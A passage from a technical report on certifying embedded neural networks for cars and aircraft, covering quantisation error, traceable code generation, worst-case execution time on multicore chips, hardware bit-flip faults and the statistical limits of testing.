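|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point, C code on an embedded processor | 0.0000007 | Yes |
| 16-bit floating point | 0.003 | Yes |
| bfloat16, a 16-bit format with fewer significant digits | 0.02 | No |
| 16-bit integers | 0.0004 | Yes |
| 14-bit integers | 0.002 | Yes |
| 12-bit integers | 0.02 | No |
| 10-bit integers | 0.03 | No |

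The experiment did not include 8-bit integers. Each bit removed roughly doubles the rounding error, so the same method with 8 bits would probably produce an error about fifteen times the limit. Developers can get better results by simulating quantisation during training, but they then have to verify a different network.

With this method, the software team needs only the trained model's outputs and the permitted difference, not the correct answers. But the differences in the table are the largest found on test samples, and another input could produce a larger one. Valot and colleagues leave a proof of the limit to future work.

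Tools that bound the difference between two networks could supply this proof. *QEBVerif* (2022) defines a quantisation error bound as a limit on how far a quantised network's output can differ from the original's for any input in a given region. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (Debbas, Goubault and Putot, 2026) passes zonotopes through both networks and subtracts the results. It treats rounding and clamping as one operation, which adds one new error symbol per neuron instead of two and gives tighter bounds.

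The method was tested on the ACAS Xu collision avoidance networks. For the two smallest input regions, its more precise version gave bounds that were on average 70–85% narrower than those of QEBVerif's comparable method, and took 65–80% less time. For larger regions, QEBVerif's bounds were tighter. A simpler version was about 300 times faster on average but gave looser bounds. These networks are very small, so the results do not show that the method would work for a camera network.

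Engineers can also verify the quantised network directly, without comparing it to the original. The proof then covers the numbers the chip uses, and integer sums do not depend on the order of addition as long as they stay within range. Verification is no easier, though, because the steps that rounding creates remain even when the state of every ReLU is fixed. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026) proves that the problem remains NP-complete for properties made up of linear conditions. It also clarifies that an earlier result, commonly misread as putting quantised networks in a harder class, relies on properties written at the level of individual bits. In practice, according to Debbas and colleagues, the exact methods need a lot of computation and scale poorly to larger networks.

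Verifying the generated C code would cover errors from rounding, operation order and coding at once. Manino and colleagues assembled 912 C programs, ranging from single activation functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters, each with a property to check and an expected verdict. They gave eight general-purpose software verifiers 15 minutes per program. On average, a verifier gave the correct verdict on 11% of the programs, the wrong verdict on 3%, and no verdict on the rest.

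CBMC solved the most problems, 371, but also raised 121 false alarms. ESBMC solved 162 and made no errors. Only PeSCo declared faulty programs safe, in ten cases. CBMC solved 80 of the 331 properties taken from VNN-COMP and the other tools solved none, although the networks were small by that competition's standards.

Many false alarms came from mathematical functions such as the exponential, because C lets each library determine their exact results. Supplying the code of one such library almost eliminated CBMC's false alarms on the affected programs. Progress since then has been uneven. The 2025 version of ESBMC solved 231 programs with ten errors, and the 2026 version solved 114 with none. For now, software verifiers can check individual layers and very small networks, but not a complete perception component.

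Kushner, McCleeary and Brain (2026), in *Lazy Arithmetic using Systolic Arrays for Closing the Verification Gap*, propose changing the arithmetic instead. Their method computes the most significant part of a number first and continues only if a decision needs more. If the first part shows that a sum is −3, give or take 0.5, a ReLU will output 0 and the rest of the calculation is unnecessary. In one example network, the first 8-bit part was enough for 92.3% of 8.9 million comparisons. Convolution layers never needed more than two parts, but max pooling, which selects the largest of several values, needed up to 1,151 because some of the values were exactly equal.

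This approach also identifies the inputs for which a fixed low precision could change a decision. In their image classifiers, Kushner and colleagues found that quantisation errors were rare and hard to predict but had significant effects. The software version has considerable overhead, and the team is still developing the hardware that should remove it.

### Code generators designed for certification

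An assessor also needs to be able to trace the model to the code. ACETONE, which is designed to make this possible, generates C code from a trained feed-forward network. *Extension of ACETONE C code generator for multi-core architectures* (Aït-Aïssa, Carle and colleagues, 2026) describes how the tool reads the layers from an ONNX file or one of three other formats, sorts them so that each layer follows those it depends on, and fills in a C template for each. A reviewer can therefore compare each block of code with the layer it implements. The code stores the layers' results in memory reserved in advance. The extension distributes the layers over several processor cores but leaves the code for each layer unchanged.

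In the trial by Valot and colleagues, ACETONE's code for a network that calculates aircraft loads stayed within 0.0000007 of the trained model on 2,000 test samples. But the team always had to adapt the exported ONNX file before a code generator would accept it. The weight estimator uses LSTM layers, which carry information from one time step to the next. None of the generators they considered could handle these layers, so they rebuilt that network by hand in SCADE, a design tool for safety-critical software. Each such manual change needs its own review.

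AIDGE, an open-source platform from a French research project, is meant to cover the whole path from training to deployment. In *Thinking the Certification Process of Embedded ML-Based Aeronautical Components Using AIDGE*, Perotto, Fernandes Pires and colleagues want every conversion to be repeatable, with all parameters and random seeds recorded. They also want each layer to keep the same label from the model to the source code. According to their summary of DO-178C, software at levels B and C needs traces down to the source code, and level A needs them down to the executable program. Engineers can use the labels to check that conversion has neither lost nor added a layer, but not to explain why a particular weight has its value, so training still creates a traceability problem.

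Aidge is an open platform, but its documentation lists an option to use ONNX Runtime for operators that Aidge does not support. The option is off by default, and a certification project would have good reason to leave it off, because the trace through Aidge's own code would end at that library.

The ONNX format is part of the problem. *The CAISAR Platform* (2025) counts 193 operators, and *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026) notes that the format has no formal semantics, or mathematically precise definition of what a model computes. *TorchLean* (2026) adds that an operator's meaning depends on the version of the operator set. Two tools can therefore read the same file and implement slightly different networks.

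The SONNX working group is developing a restricted safety profile to remove such ambiguities. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) described the group as still at a very early stage. In the 2026 conference talk *SONNX*, Jenn presented the group's first results and said it aims to meet industrial safety needs while keeping to the ONNX standard.

One offshoot, the repository *Verified Tensor Operators for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, already connects the profile to code. It describes each operator in words, formulas and examples, then defines it formally in the verification tool Why3. The researchers prove that a detailed implementation matches the mathematical definition, and Why3 extracts C code from that implementation. The work so far covers a selection of operators and a specification of logistic regression, a model far simpler than a camera network.

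The C code must still be compiled. Valot and colleagues switched off optimisation to limit the compiler's effects, but a verified compiler offers stronger evidence. The developers of CompCert, for example, used a proof assistant to prove that the assembly code it generates preserves the behaviour of the C program, including floating-point operations. Combining this with a proof about the C code would extend a guarantee to the assembly code, though the proof about the C code is currently the weaker of the two.

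None of this helps if the network runs through a closed vendor library. Perotto and colleagues point out that although TensorFlow and PyTorch are open source, deployment to the target hardware relies on additional modules that are proprietary or opaque. Without the source code, an assessor cannot trace a layer to its implementation or determine the order of additions, and an update may change both the implementation and the order. The manufacturer can compare the library's outputs with those of a reference program, but only on selected inputs.

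Such comparisons can catch more faults when the model uses integer arithmetic. If the model description fixes every rounding and clamping step, the library's output must match the reference exactly, and even a one-bit difference reveals a fault that a floating-point tolerance might hide. Manufacturers can also avoid accelerators. Aït-Aïssa and colleagues report that aviation is not yet ready to use them on board aircraft, so they generate code for ordinary multi-core processors, which they consider suitable for small and medium-sized networks.

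## Guaranteeing that the answer arrives on time

A network that keeps its accuracy after conversion can still cause an accident if its answer arrives too late. At 50 km/h, a car travels 1.4 metres in 100 milliseconds, so a brake command that arrives that late can turn a near miss into a collision. In a real-time system, a correct result that arrives after its deadline counts as a failure. The braking camera delivers a new picture every 33 milliseconds. If the network needs 40 milliseconds per picture and skips none, it falls 0.2 seconds behind in the first second, and the delay keeps growing.

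To rule out a late answer, engineers need a worst-case execution time (WCET) that holds for every picture the network may receive. They add the time needed to capture the picture, run the braking program and wait for other software, then compare the total with the deadline. If a late answer is still possible, its probability has to fit into the same failure budget as missed detections, because it has the same effect as missing a detection in that picture.

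### Counting the cycles

Static analysis bounds a program's running time from its code and a model of the processor, without running it. In ordinary software, the hard part is finding how often each loop can repeat and which path takes longest. A plain feed-forward network avoids most of this difficulty because the layer sizes fix every loop count, and the few branches that depend on data, such as those in the ReLU, take about the same time either way.

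For a network with the dimensions of those in ACAS Xu (5 inputs, six layers of 50 neurons and 5 outputs), the number of multiplications is

5 × 50 + 5 × (50 × 50) + 50 × 5 = 13,000.

Suppose a network performs 13,000 multiplications. If each takes at most 10 processor cycles, including loading the numbers and adding the product, the network needs at most 130,000 cycles. On a 100 MHz processor, that is 1.3 milliseconds.

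The count of 13,000 multiplications is certain, but 10 cycles for each is an assumption, and the actual number depends heavily on the processor. *Automatic predictable C code generation of machine learning models for avionics systems* (De Albuquerque Silva, 2021) lists a static bound of 29,349,530 cycles for one ACAS Xu network, or 0.29 seconds at 100 MHz. If that network has the dimensions above, the bound is about 2,260 cycles per multiplication. A chip without floating-point hardware, which needs a subroutine for each multiplication, could explain much of the difference from 10 cycles.

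The number format can determine whether a deadline can be guaranteed. In *Designing Neural Networks for Real-Time Systems* (2020), the controller of a model racing car must produce an output every 100 milliseconds. On Patmos, a 50 MHz processor designed for timing analysis, the analysis gave an upper bound of 82.83 milliseconds with fixed-point arithmetic, but it became too inaccurate to guarantee the deadline with floating-point arithmetic.

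### What breaks the calculation on faster hardware

Faster processors rely on caches, small memories that hold recently used data. Suppose a 1 GHz processor needs 10 cycles per multiplication when the weight is in the cache and 110 when it has to come from main memory. With every weight in the cache, the example network takes 0.13 milliseconds. If the analysis cannot show that any of the weights will be in the cache, it has to assume 110 cycles for every multiplication, and the bound becomes 1.43 milliseconds. This is slightly longer than the bound for the simple processor, which has a tenth of the clock frequency.

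Several cores on one chip usually share a cache, a memory bus and the main memory. Programs on different cores can delay or otherwise disturb one another by using these shared resources, which is called interference. It can be rare and severe. When Aït-Aïssa and colleagues used ACETONE to run an image classifier on four cores of a Texas Instruments chip, one layer took about 500,000 cycles in nine of ten runs and far more in the tenth.

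Engineers often cannot calculate such effects because they do not know the chip well enough. *Assurance of Multicore Processors* (Jean, Mutuel and Soulat, 2020), a Thales report for the FAA, notes that avionics suppliers get only partial information from chip manufacturers. Graphics processors (GPUs) are even harder to analyse because they run thousands of small tasks side by side, and vendors generally do not document how the hardware schedules them. *Real-Time Neural Network Inference on a Custom RISC-V Multicore Vector Processor* (2024) points out that designers also optimise GPUs for average speed.

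Some models have unpredictable running times on any hardware because the amount of work depends on the image. A network with early exit stops after a few layers if its confidence score is already high enough. This lowers the average time, but the worst case is still the full network plus the confidence checks. Many object detectors propose boxes and then compare them in pairs to remove duplicates. This can take 4,950 comparisons for 100 boxes and 499,500 for 1,000, so the detector is slowest on a crowded street. Developers can bound the worst-case time by limiting the number of boxes, but they have to show that the limit never discards a pedestrian in front of the car.

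### Limiting interference by design

Engineers can reserve part of the cache and of main memory for each core, so that one program cannot displace another's data. But the cores still share other parts of the chip. *On DoS Attacks Exploiting Input Representativeness in Mixed-Criticality Systems* (Benatti, Reghenzani and Zaccaria, 2026) describes an earlier attack that filled the registers in which a shared cache tracks pending requests. The attack slowed programs by up to 300 times, even though the cache was partitioned.

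Bandwidth regulation limits the traffic itself by counting each core's memory accesses and suspending any core that has used up its allowance for the current period. Suppose the other cores may together make 10,000 accesses per one-millisecond period, and each access can delay the network by at most 20 nanoseconds. The network is then delayed by at most 0.2 milliseconds per period. An inference that takes 1.3 milliseconds without these delays overlaps at most three periods with them, so its bound rises to 1.9 milliseconds. The 20-nanosecond figure must again come from knowledge of the chip.

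Another option is to fix in advance what each core does and when. Aït-Aïssa and colleagues treat every layer as a task with its own WCET and assign the tasks to cores before generating the code. Where one core needs another's result, it waits for a flag in shared memory, and the timing calculation continues from when the slowest core finishes. In one block of their classifier, one core needs 1.48 billion cycles for its two convolutions, so the whole block takes about that long, although the other three cores finish sooner.

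With four cores, the calculated WCET fell by 46% in the part of the network that has parallel branches, but by only 8% overall. Two early convolution layers, which were not split across the cores, account for 83% of the total. Measurements on the chip showed gains of 31% and 8%, respectively. The calculated figures do not apply to that chip because the analysis tool, OTAWA, had no model of its cores, so the team compiled the code for a simpler ARM processor. They also did not analyze interference, but added a margin to each WCET to represent it.

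*MultiVic* (Kirschner, Dudzik and colleagues, 2025) describes a processor whose cores need no such margin. Each core can access only its own private memory, and a separate management core moves all data on a precomputed schedule. Only the external main memory has variable timing, so the schedule allows for its slowest response. The more common approach gives each core fixed time slots on a shared bus. If four cores have equal slots, each can use at most a quarter of the bandwidth, even when the others are idle.

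The team multiplied two 1,024 × 1,024 matrices 100 times on each version of the design, and the running time varied very little. At its highest clock frequency, the eight-core version would need 4.33 seconds for one run, or about 250 million multiplications per second. That is slow for a neural network that processes camera images, though the prototype runs on a reprogrammable chip with a low clock frequency. The data flow also must not depend on the input, so the design can't use early exit unless the schedule always reserves time for the full network. The team has not yet built the compiler for complete networks.

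### What aviation authorities require of multicore chips

EASA's *AMC 20-193 Use of multi-core processors* (2022) describes one acceptable way to show that a multi-core chip is safe to use on an aircraft. It applies when at least two cores are active and the chip or any of its software has assurance level A, B or C. The FAA's *AC 20-193* (2024) has the same scope.

Applicants must identify the interference channels, the properties of the platform through which one program could disturb another, and verify that their countermeasures work. For levels A and B, they must also show that the software never demands more of the shared resources than the chip can provide. Finally, every program must have enough time to finish when all software and hardware are running in the final configuration.

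The effort depends on how well the programs are separated. With robust partitioning, no program can corrupt another's memory, exceed its share of the resources or use more than its allotted time, whatever the other cores are doing. Applicants who demonstrate this may determine the WCET of each program separately. Other applicants may do so only for programs they have shown to be protected from interference. For the rest, they must determine the WCET by analysis and confirm it by tests on the real chip with everything running. EASA considers simulation less reliable because the chip's internal mechanisms are proprietary.

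Two conditions matter particularly for neural networks. The guidance assumes that software stays on the core assigned to it at start-up, so an inference library that moves work between cores needs additional justification. EASA exempts graphics processors from the interference objectives only if they connect to the other cores solely through conventional data buses, which excludes GPUs that share memory or a cache with those cores.

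In September 2024, Collins Aerospace announced the first FAA approval of a fully enabled multicore processor (Seapower, *RTX's Collins Aerospace Receives First-Ever FAA Approval to Increase Cockpit Processing Power*, 2024). The processor, part of a cockpit display, can use all its cores at once for software of every assurance level. The display had completed over 6,000 hours of flight tests, according to AviTrader's *Collins Aerospace secures first FAA approval for multi-core processor*.

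The approval shows that an applicant can satisfy the authority about interference even when the most critical software shares the chip. In principle, a learned component of low assurance level could therefore run on the same chip as a level A function. Inference would use memory heavily because it constantly loads weights, and the partitioning evidence would have to cover that traffic. Neither announcement mentions a neural network, and the approval does not settle how to bound a network's execution time on a GPU.

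### Estimating the bound from measurements

When engineers have no usable model of the chip, they can measure the running time many times and extrapolate. Measurement-based probabilistic timing analysis produces a time together with the probability that a run exceeds it. It relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare, extreme values. In one version, engineers choose a high threshold t and fit a curve to the times above it:

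P(T > t + y) = P(T > t) × (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ).

Here T is the running time, σ describes the spread of the excess times, and ξ describes how slowly the tail decays. For ξ = 0, the last factor becomes e^(−y/σ).

Suppose engineers measure 10,000 inferences, 100 of them take longer than 20 milliseconds, and σ is 0.5 milliseconds. For a deadline of 33 milliseconds, y is 13 milliseconds. With ξ = 0, the probability of a late answer is 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ per picture. At 108,000 pictures an hour, this is just under 10⁻⁸ per hour, the kind of target used at the strictest levels. With ξ = 0.1, the probability is 3 × 10⁻⁸ per picture, or one late answer about every 340 hours. An estimate of ξ from 100 values has a standard error of about 0.1, so the engineers can hardly distinguish between the two cases with these measurements.

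The method also has preconditions, of which Benatti and colleagues list three. The statistical behaviour of the measured times must stay the same throughout, and the times must be free of both short-range and long-range dependence. Independence is easier to achieve on processors that randomise their caches, but most edge AI chips do not randomise theirs.

SAFEXPLAIN, an EU project on AI in cars, trains and spacecraft, tried this approach on such a chip, Nvidia's Orin. *SAFEXPLAIN*, a paper on the project, describes a plan to configure the platform to make its timing as regular as possible and to use probabilistic analysis for the remaining variation. By March 2024, according to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1*, the partners had analysed and configured Orin and moved their three case studies to it. They described this as the basis for real-time guarantees, which they had not yet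 provided.

Later work funded by the project shows that the preconditions seldom hold. In *Detecting Low-Density Mixtures in High-Quantile Tails for pWCET Estimation*, Manau, Vilardell and colleagues ran 2,790 combinations of typical AI operations, such as matrix multiplication, on Orin's CPU cores. Only 39 passed the standard statistical tests. The researchers used the manufacturer's default Linux setup, so a carefully configured system might do better. They did not test the GPU, which shares the chip's last cache level with the CPU cores.

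Even those tests can miss a rare slow mode. If one run in 100,000 takes much longer than the others, 1,000 measurements have a 99% chance of missing it, yet at 30 camera pictures a second it would occur about once an hour. No statistical test can detect a mode that is absent from the data. Manau and colleagues address the case where the data include a few slow runs, but too few for the usual tests to detect. Their method checks whether the most extreme times change the estimate of ξ more than chance would explain and, if so, fits the curve only to those times.

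Of the 39 combinations, 5 passed this check outright, 25 had enough inconsistent values for the method to choose a new threshold, and 9 needed more measurements. In one example, the uncorrected exponential curve was 0.27% below the observed time at a probability of 10⁻⁴, and the corrected one was 0.08% above it. These errors are small, but a probability of 10⁻⁴ per picture would mean about eleven late answers an hour. Engineers would have to run the camera for more than 10,000 years to check a probability of 10⁻¹³ directly.

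### Whether probabilistic bounds are sound evidence

Supporters of probabilistic analysis argue that the alternatives are worse on complex chips. Without a good hardware model, static analysis is either impossible or so cautious that most of the processor's capacity goes unused, and the longest time measured in testing doesn't show whether longer ones are possible. Safety engineers also accept failure probabilities for hardware, and the probability of a late answer would fit into the same calculation.

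Critics reply that a chip's failure rate comes from long experience with similar parts, while a timing bound depends on whether the tests resembled actual use. Benatti and colleagues call making tests resemble actual use a long-standing challenge. They show in simulations that an attacker who manipulates sensor data could force a program onto slow paths that nobody measured. They propose monitoring running times during operation, but acknowledge that their synthetic evaluation cannot show that this works in real systems.

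This objection is weaker for a plain feed-forward network than for most software, because the network performs the same operations on every picture. It applies fully to detectors with a variable number of boxes and to the programs on the other cores, whose memory traffic may change with their own inputs. Extrapolation is a problem for all of them, because a probability of 10⁻¹³ derived from 10,000 measurements depends mainly on the assumed shape of the tail. Such a probability is therefore weak evidence on its own for the strictest levels.

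A simple timer can detect a late answer. If the system can then switch to a conventional function and still act in time, safety no longer depends on the rarest, longest execution times. Engineers then need the time bound only to predict how often the system will switch, and they can check a rate of once in 340 hours by testing.

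## Hardware faults during inference

Proofs and timing bounds assume that the chip stores every weight correctly and executes every instruction as designed. Kushner and colleagues point out that bit flips on the device break guarantees obtained on a development platform. A timer cannot detect a wrong answer if it arrives on time.

A permanent fault, such as a broken connection inside the chip, remains until someone replaces the part. A transient fault leaves the chip undamaged but corrupts a value, typically by flipping a bit. *RAPID-DNN* (Debnath, Guha and colleagues, 2026) lists causes including radiation, voltage fluctuations, heat and ageing, and adds that edge devices are more exposed because they often run at reduced voltage to save power. A design error is a systematic fault shared by every chip of the same type, so the failure rates below do not include it.

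A transient fault can have a lasting effect if it flips a bit in a stored weight, because the error affects every image processed until the device reloads the weights. A bit flip in an intermediate result affects only the current image.

### Hardware targets in ISO 26262

ISO 26262 limits random hardware failures with three metrics. For ASIL D, it limits the failure rate to 10 FIT (failures per billion hours), or 10⁻⁸ per hour.

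| Metric | What it measures | ASIL D target |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic metric for random hardware failures (PMHF) | Average rate of failures that violate the safety goal | Below 10 FIT |
| Single-point fault metric | Share of the total failure rate that cannot violate the safety goal on its own, because the fault is harmless or a safety mechanism covers it | At least 99% |
| Latent fault metric | Share of the remaining failure rate that does not stay hidden until a second fault makes it dangerous | At least 90% |

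A broken comparator is a typical latent fault. If a comparator that checks two processor cores against each other fails, nothing happens immediately, but the next error in a core goes unnoticed. *Quantified Fault Tree Techniques for Calculating Hardware Fault Metrics*, an In Compliance Magazine article, gives the example of a steering system in which a test at every start-up checks a safety relay for a latent fault.

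Suppose the braking computer has a total failure rate of 800 FIT, all of it potentially dangerous, and its safety mechanisms cover 99%. That leaves 8 FIT, which is within the limit. At 2,000 FIT, the same coverage would leave 20 FIT, which exceeds it. A simple part can meet the failure-rate limit but still have too little coverage. Texas Instruments (2021) lists a PMHF of only 3.67 FIT for one automotive chip, but a single-point metric of 80.75%, so a designer aiming for ASIL D would need safety mechanisms elsewhere in the system.

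Researchers measure how often radiation disturbs a chip by placing it in a neutron beam. *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) reports a beam of about 3.5 million neutrons per square centimetre per second, compared with 13 per square centimetre per hour at sea level. One hour in the beam therefore corresponds to about 110,000 years of natural exposure. The error rate in FIT is the number of errors divided by the neutrons received per square centimetre, multiplied by 13 × 10⁹.

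### What one flipped bit can do

A 32-bit floating-point number has a sign bit, eight exponent bits and 23 fraction bits. For 0.5, the exponent bits are 01111110, or 126, which stands for 2¹²⁶⁻¹²⁷. Flipping the top exponent bit changes 126 to 254 and the number to 2¹²⁷, or about 1.7 × 10³⁸. The same flip turns 2 into 0. Flipping the lowest fraction bit of 0.5 changes it by only about 0.00000006.

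Flipping the top bit of an 8-bit integer shifts its value by 128 steps. In the earlier neuron with 100 inputs and weights of up to 0.5, such a flip turns a weight of 0.25 into about −0.25. If the input is 1, the sum shifts by 0.5, which is more than the worst-case combined rounding error of all 100 products.

Most flips still have no effect on the decision. A ReLU outputs zero if the value is negative both before and after the flip, max pooling keeps only the largest value, and rounding discards the low bits. The network's decision is the class with the highest score, so an error matters only if it changes which class that is. An error of 1 point is harmless if "pedestrian" leads by 3 points, but it can make the network miss the pedestrian if the lead is only 0.5.

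*Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network* (Jonckers, Vinck and colleagues, 2025) simulated single bit flips in the registers of an 8-bit accelerator. Flips in 8-bit registers rarely changed the classification. The accumulators, 32-bit registers that add up the products, were the most vulnerable because they can hold very large errors and keep their contents for longer.

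| Network and task | Accuracy without faults | Accumulator flips that changed the classification, worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Three-layer network, handwritten digits | 96.9% | About 25% |
| LeNet, a small convolutional network, handwritten digits | 98.6% | About 2.5% |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 pictures | 70.8% | About 30% |

Jonckers and colleagues attribute the last result to the network's lower accuracy, which leaves less margin between the scores. If they are right, hardware faults are most likely to disrupt the detection of pedestrians who are barely visible.

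### Fault injection step by step

Engineers first choose a fault model, usually one random bit flip per run. They then decide whether to place the faults in weights, intermediate results, registers or individual logic gates. Injecting faults in software is fast and needs no chip design, while simulating gates is slow but shows how a fault spreads through the circuit. Next they run the network without a fault to obtain a reference output, repeat the run with the same input and one fault, and compare the outputs.

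A fault is masked if the result stays correct, and detected if a safety mechanism reports it or the device visibly stops. The dangerous outcome is a silent wrong output, in which the device delivers a wrong answer with no sign of a fault. *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* (2026) reports all of these outcomes in an edge AI device exposed to electromagnetic pulses. Pulses could also corrupt the stored model while the device was idle, so checking the model only when loading it is not enough.

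The number of injections follows from the usual formula for estimating a proportion:

n = z² p(1 − p)/E².

Here p is the expected share of harmful faults, E is the margin of error, and z is 2.58 for 99% confidence. With the cautious choice p = 0.5 and a margin of one percentage point, n is about 16,600. Separate estimates for every layer and bit position need many more injections. For the intermediate results of ResNet8, a small image classifier, an established method needed 740,354 injections and more than seven hours. *TreeFI* (Bires, Traiola and colleagues, 2026) reduced this to 34,934 injections and 28 minutes by grouping values that react similarly to a bit flip. Its estimates stayed within one percentage point of an exhaustive test with 9.4 million injections.

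A margin of error of one percentage point is often too coarse for a safety target. If an accelerator has a bit-flip rate of 1,000 FIT and an estimated 0.5% of flips change the decision, the resulting failure rate is 5 FIT. But if the true share is 1.5%, the rate is 15 FIT, which exceeds the ASIL D limit. Narrowing the margin to 0.1 points takes about 33,000 fault injections.

A larger sample does not correct a wrong fault model. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) reports over three million simulator hours of gate-level simulations of a production-class GPU. Single-bit flips were a minority of the bit-flip patterns, and other faults produced zeros, infinities or invalid numbers. Bires and colleagues say they use single flips to compare sampling methods, not because the model is realistic. A manufacturer that relies on a single-flip campaign has to justify the fault model for its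 own chip.

### What the protections cover and cost

**Error-correcting memory** stores extra check bits with each word, typically 8 for every 64 bits of data. The usual code corrects one flipped bit per word and detects two. It does not protect calculations, and it can fail when one particle flips several neighbouring bits. In *A Radiation-Hardened, Fault-Aware Quantized Neural Network That Self-Heals*, Ma and Bloom (2026) simulated particle strikes, a third of which flipped more than one bit. In the simulation, the code let a device run 1.62 times as long before it had to reload clean weights if the prediction error was allowed to grow by 5%, but only 1.07 times as long if the error was allowed to grow by 50%.

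The paper's own method achieved 2.04 and 1.96 without storing copies. It trains the network so that its weights follow a fixed mathematical pattern, then replaces outliers with estimates during inference. The estimates keep the predictions useful, but a proof about the original weights does not apply to the estimated ones.

Lockstep runs the same instructions on two identical cores and compares the results. *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (Andreasyan, Struve et al., 2026) describes it as the dominant mechanism for ASIL D and cites a processor certified to that level in 2025, which combines lockstep with error-correcting memory. Lockstep detects an error but does not identify which core is right, so the system must repeat the calculation or switch to a fallback. Triple redundancy adds a third copy and takes a majority vote, using more than three times the chip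 area and power of a single core. Neither method detects a design error that all the copies share.

Duplicating a whole AI accelerator is expensive, so *Safe-NEureka* (Tedeschi, Ghionda et al., 2026) splits an existing one into two halves. For critical tasks, both halves do the same calculation at slightly different times, and for other tasks they share the work. The design also triplicates the small controller and protects the memory interface with error-correcting codes. In tests with 100,000 injected faults per scenario, the share of faults causing wrong results fell from 6.5–7.6% to 0.20–0.25%. The design needs 15% more area, and throughput falls by 48% in the redundant mode. Recovery takes a fixed number of cycles for a given layer, so engineers can include it in the worst-case execution time.

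The unprotected accelerator masked more than 90% of the faults, but that is well short of 99%. The protected version would exceed 99% if the injected faults were equally likely in practice. However, the experiment covered only transient faults, and the single-point metric also includes permanent ones.

**Range limits** cut off implausibly large values between layers. Chen, Li and Pattabiraman (2020), in *A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction*, introduced Ranger, which records the largest values on a sample of training data and uses them as limits. If the limit is 10 and a fault turns a 2 into 1,026, the next layer receives 10. The value is still wrong, but often close enough for a correct decision. In six image classifiers, silent wrong outputs fell from 14.92% to 0.44% of injected faults, with about 0.5% more computation. In one steering network, they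 fell only from 20.42% to 7.35%. The tests left out the last layer because range limits do not help there. The researchers suggest duplication for that layer.

Chen and colleagues tested Ranger only with 32-bit and 16-bit numbers, but expected similar benefits with 8-bit numbers. Later results from Jonckers and colleagues give reason to doubt this. Their accelerator clips every layer's result to 8 bits, yet up to 30% of bit flips in the accumulator still changed the classification. Ma and Bloom add that clipping suits classifiers better than networks that estimate a quantity, where the size of a value matters as well as its rank.

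**Checksums** use a property of matrix multiplication, which accounts for most of the work in a network. If C = AB, the sum of all entries in C equals the column sums of A multiplied by the row sums of B. For example, let

A = [1 2; 3 4], B = [5 6; 7 8], C = [19 22; 43 50].

The column sums of A are 4 and 6, and the row sums of B are 11 and 15. The check gives 4 × 11 + 6 × 15 = 134, which is also the sum of the entries in C. If a bit flip changes the 22 in C to 150, the entries add up to 262 and the device detects the error. For two 100 × 100 matrices, the product takes a million multiplications, while the check takes 100 multiplications and about 30,000 additions.

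The checksum method dates from 1984. *Anatomy of High-Performance GEMM with Online Fault Tolerance on GPUs* (2023) describes a version that also corrects errors during the calculation. *Making Convolutions Resilient via Algorithm-Based Error Detection Techniques* (2020) extends checksums to convolutions but notes that they cover only linear operations, so a ReLU needs separate protection. Cano-Páez, Entrena and Lindoso (2026) object in *ESupNNet* that such methods do not necessarily protect stored weights. If a bit in a weight flips before the device calculates the row sums, both sides of the check use the wrong weight and match, so the error goes undetected. Calculating these sums before deployment and keeping them in protected memory allows the check to detect the error.

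**Selective duplication** protects only the layers where faults do the most damage. Tedeschi and colleagues list one design that triplicates selected layers. It needs 6.7% more logic for a digit classifier but 56.2% more for a very small flower classifier. Debnath and colleagues avoid copies by distributing layers across two kinds of accelerator according to each layer's sensitivity to faults. In their simulations, this raised accuracy under faults by an average of 9.81 percentage points and increased latency by 2.38%.

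Kushner and colleagues propose triplicating only the most significant bits. This may leave some dangerous bits unprotected. Ma and Bloom cite a study of 8-bit and similar networks in which faults in a more significant bit often did less damage than faults in a lower one. Any selective scheme therefore depends on the fault-injection campaign used to choose what to protect, and engineers have to repeat that campaign after retraining.

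### Whether networks are naturally fault tolerant

Neural networks mask a high share of faults, which is the argument for their natural tolerance, but they also occupy much of the chip, so more faults hit them. In beam tests on a low-power edge chip, *Experimental evaluation of neutron-induced errors on a multicore RISC-V platform* (2022) found that a small digit classifier had a silent error rate 3.2 times the average across five programs, because it made the heaviest use of processor and memory.

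Average accuracy is also the wrong measure. If the braking computer suffers one bit flip every 100,000 hours (10,000 FIT) and 2.5% of flips change a decision, flips cause one wrong decision every four million hours, or about every 430 billion pictures. That is too rare for any accuracy test to detect, but the rate is 250 FIT, 25 times the ASIL D limit.

Whether those 250 FIT are dangerous depends on where the flips occur. In the earlier example, the car fails to brake only after four consecutive misses. The braking program therefore tolerates a flip in an accumulator, which spoils one picture, but a flipped weight can cause the same miss in every picture. If the device checks its weights every 66 milliseconds and immediately reloads any that are wrong, a flipped weight can affect at most about three pictures at 30 pictures a second. If the device checks them only at start-up, the error remains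 for the rest of the journey.

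## What testing can guarantee statistically

Engineers choose the number of fault injections with a formula for estimating a proportion. They can use similar statistics to estimate how often the neural network itself makes mistakes. For a network that processes camera images, tests have to supply most of the evidence, because engineers have no precise specification that they could prove the network meets.

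Suppose the network fails on a randomly chosen input with probability p. It then passes n independent tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ α,

a network with a failure probability of p or more has at most a chance α of passing all n tests. A manufacturer whose network passes them can therefore claim with confidence 1 − α that its failure probability is below p. For 95% confidence, α is 0.05 and n is about 3/p.

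| Claim, with 95% confidence | Failure-free tests needed |
|---|---|
| The network misses fewer than 1% of pedestrians | 299 pedestrians |
| It fails on fewer than one input in 10,000 | 29,956 inputs |
| The car fails to brake in fewer than one encounter in 10⁸, the limit from the braking example | About 300 million encounters |
| The system fails less than once in 10⁹ hours | About 3 billion hours, or 340,000 years |

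A single failure raises the required number of tests from 29,956 to about 47,400. If the developers retrain the network to correct the failure, they have to restart the tests, because the earlier ones were of a different network. The tests must also be independent. If 30,000 pictures come from 300 encounters, and the network tends to get either all or none of an encounter's pictures right, they provide little more evidence than 300 independent tests.

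### Why nobody can test for 10⁻⁹

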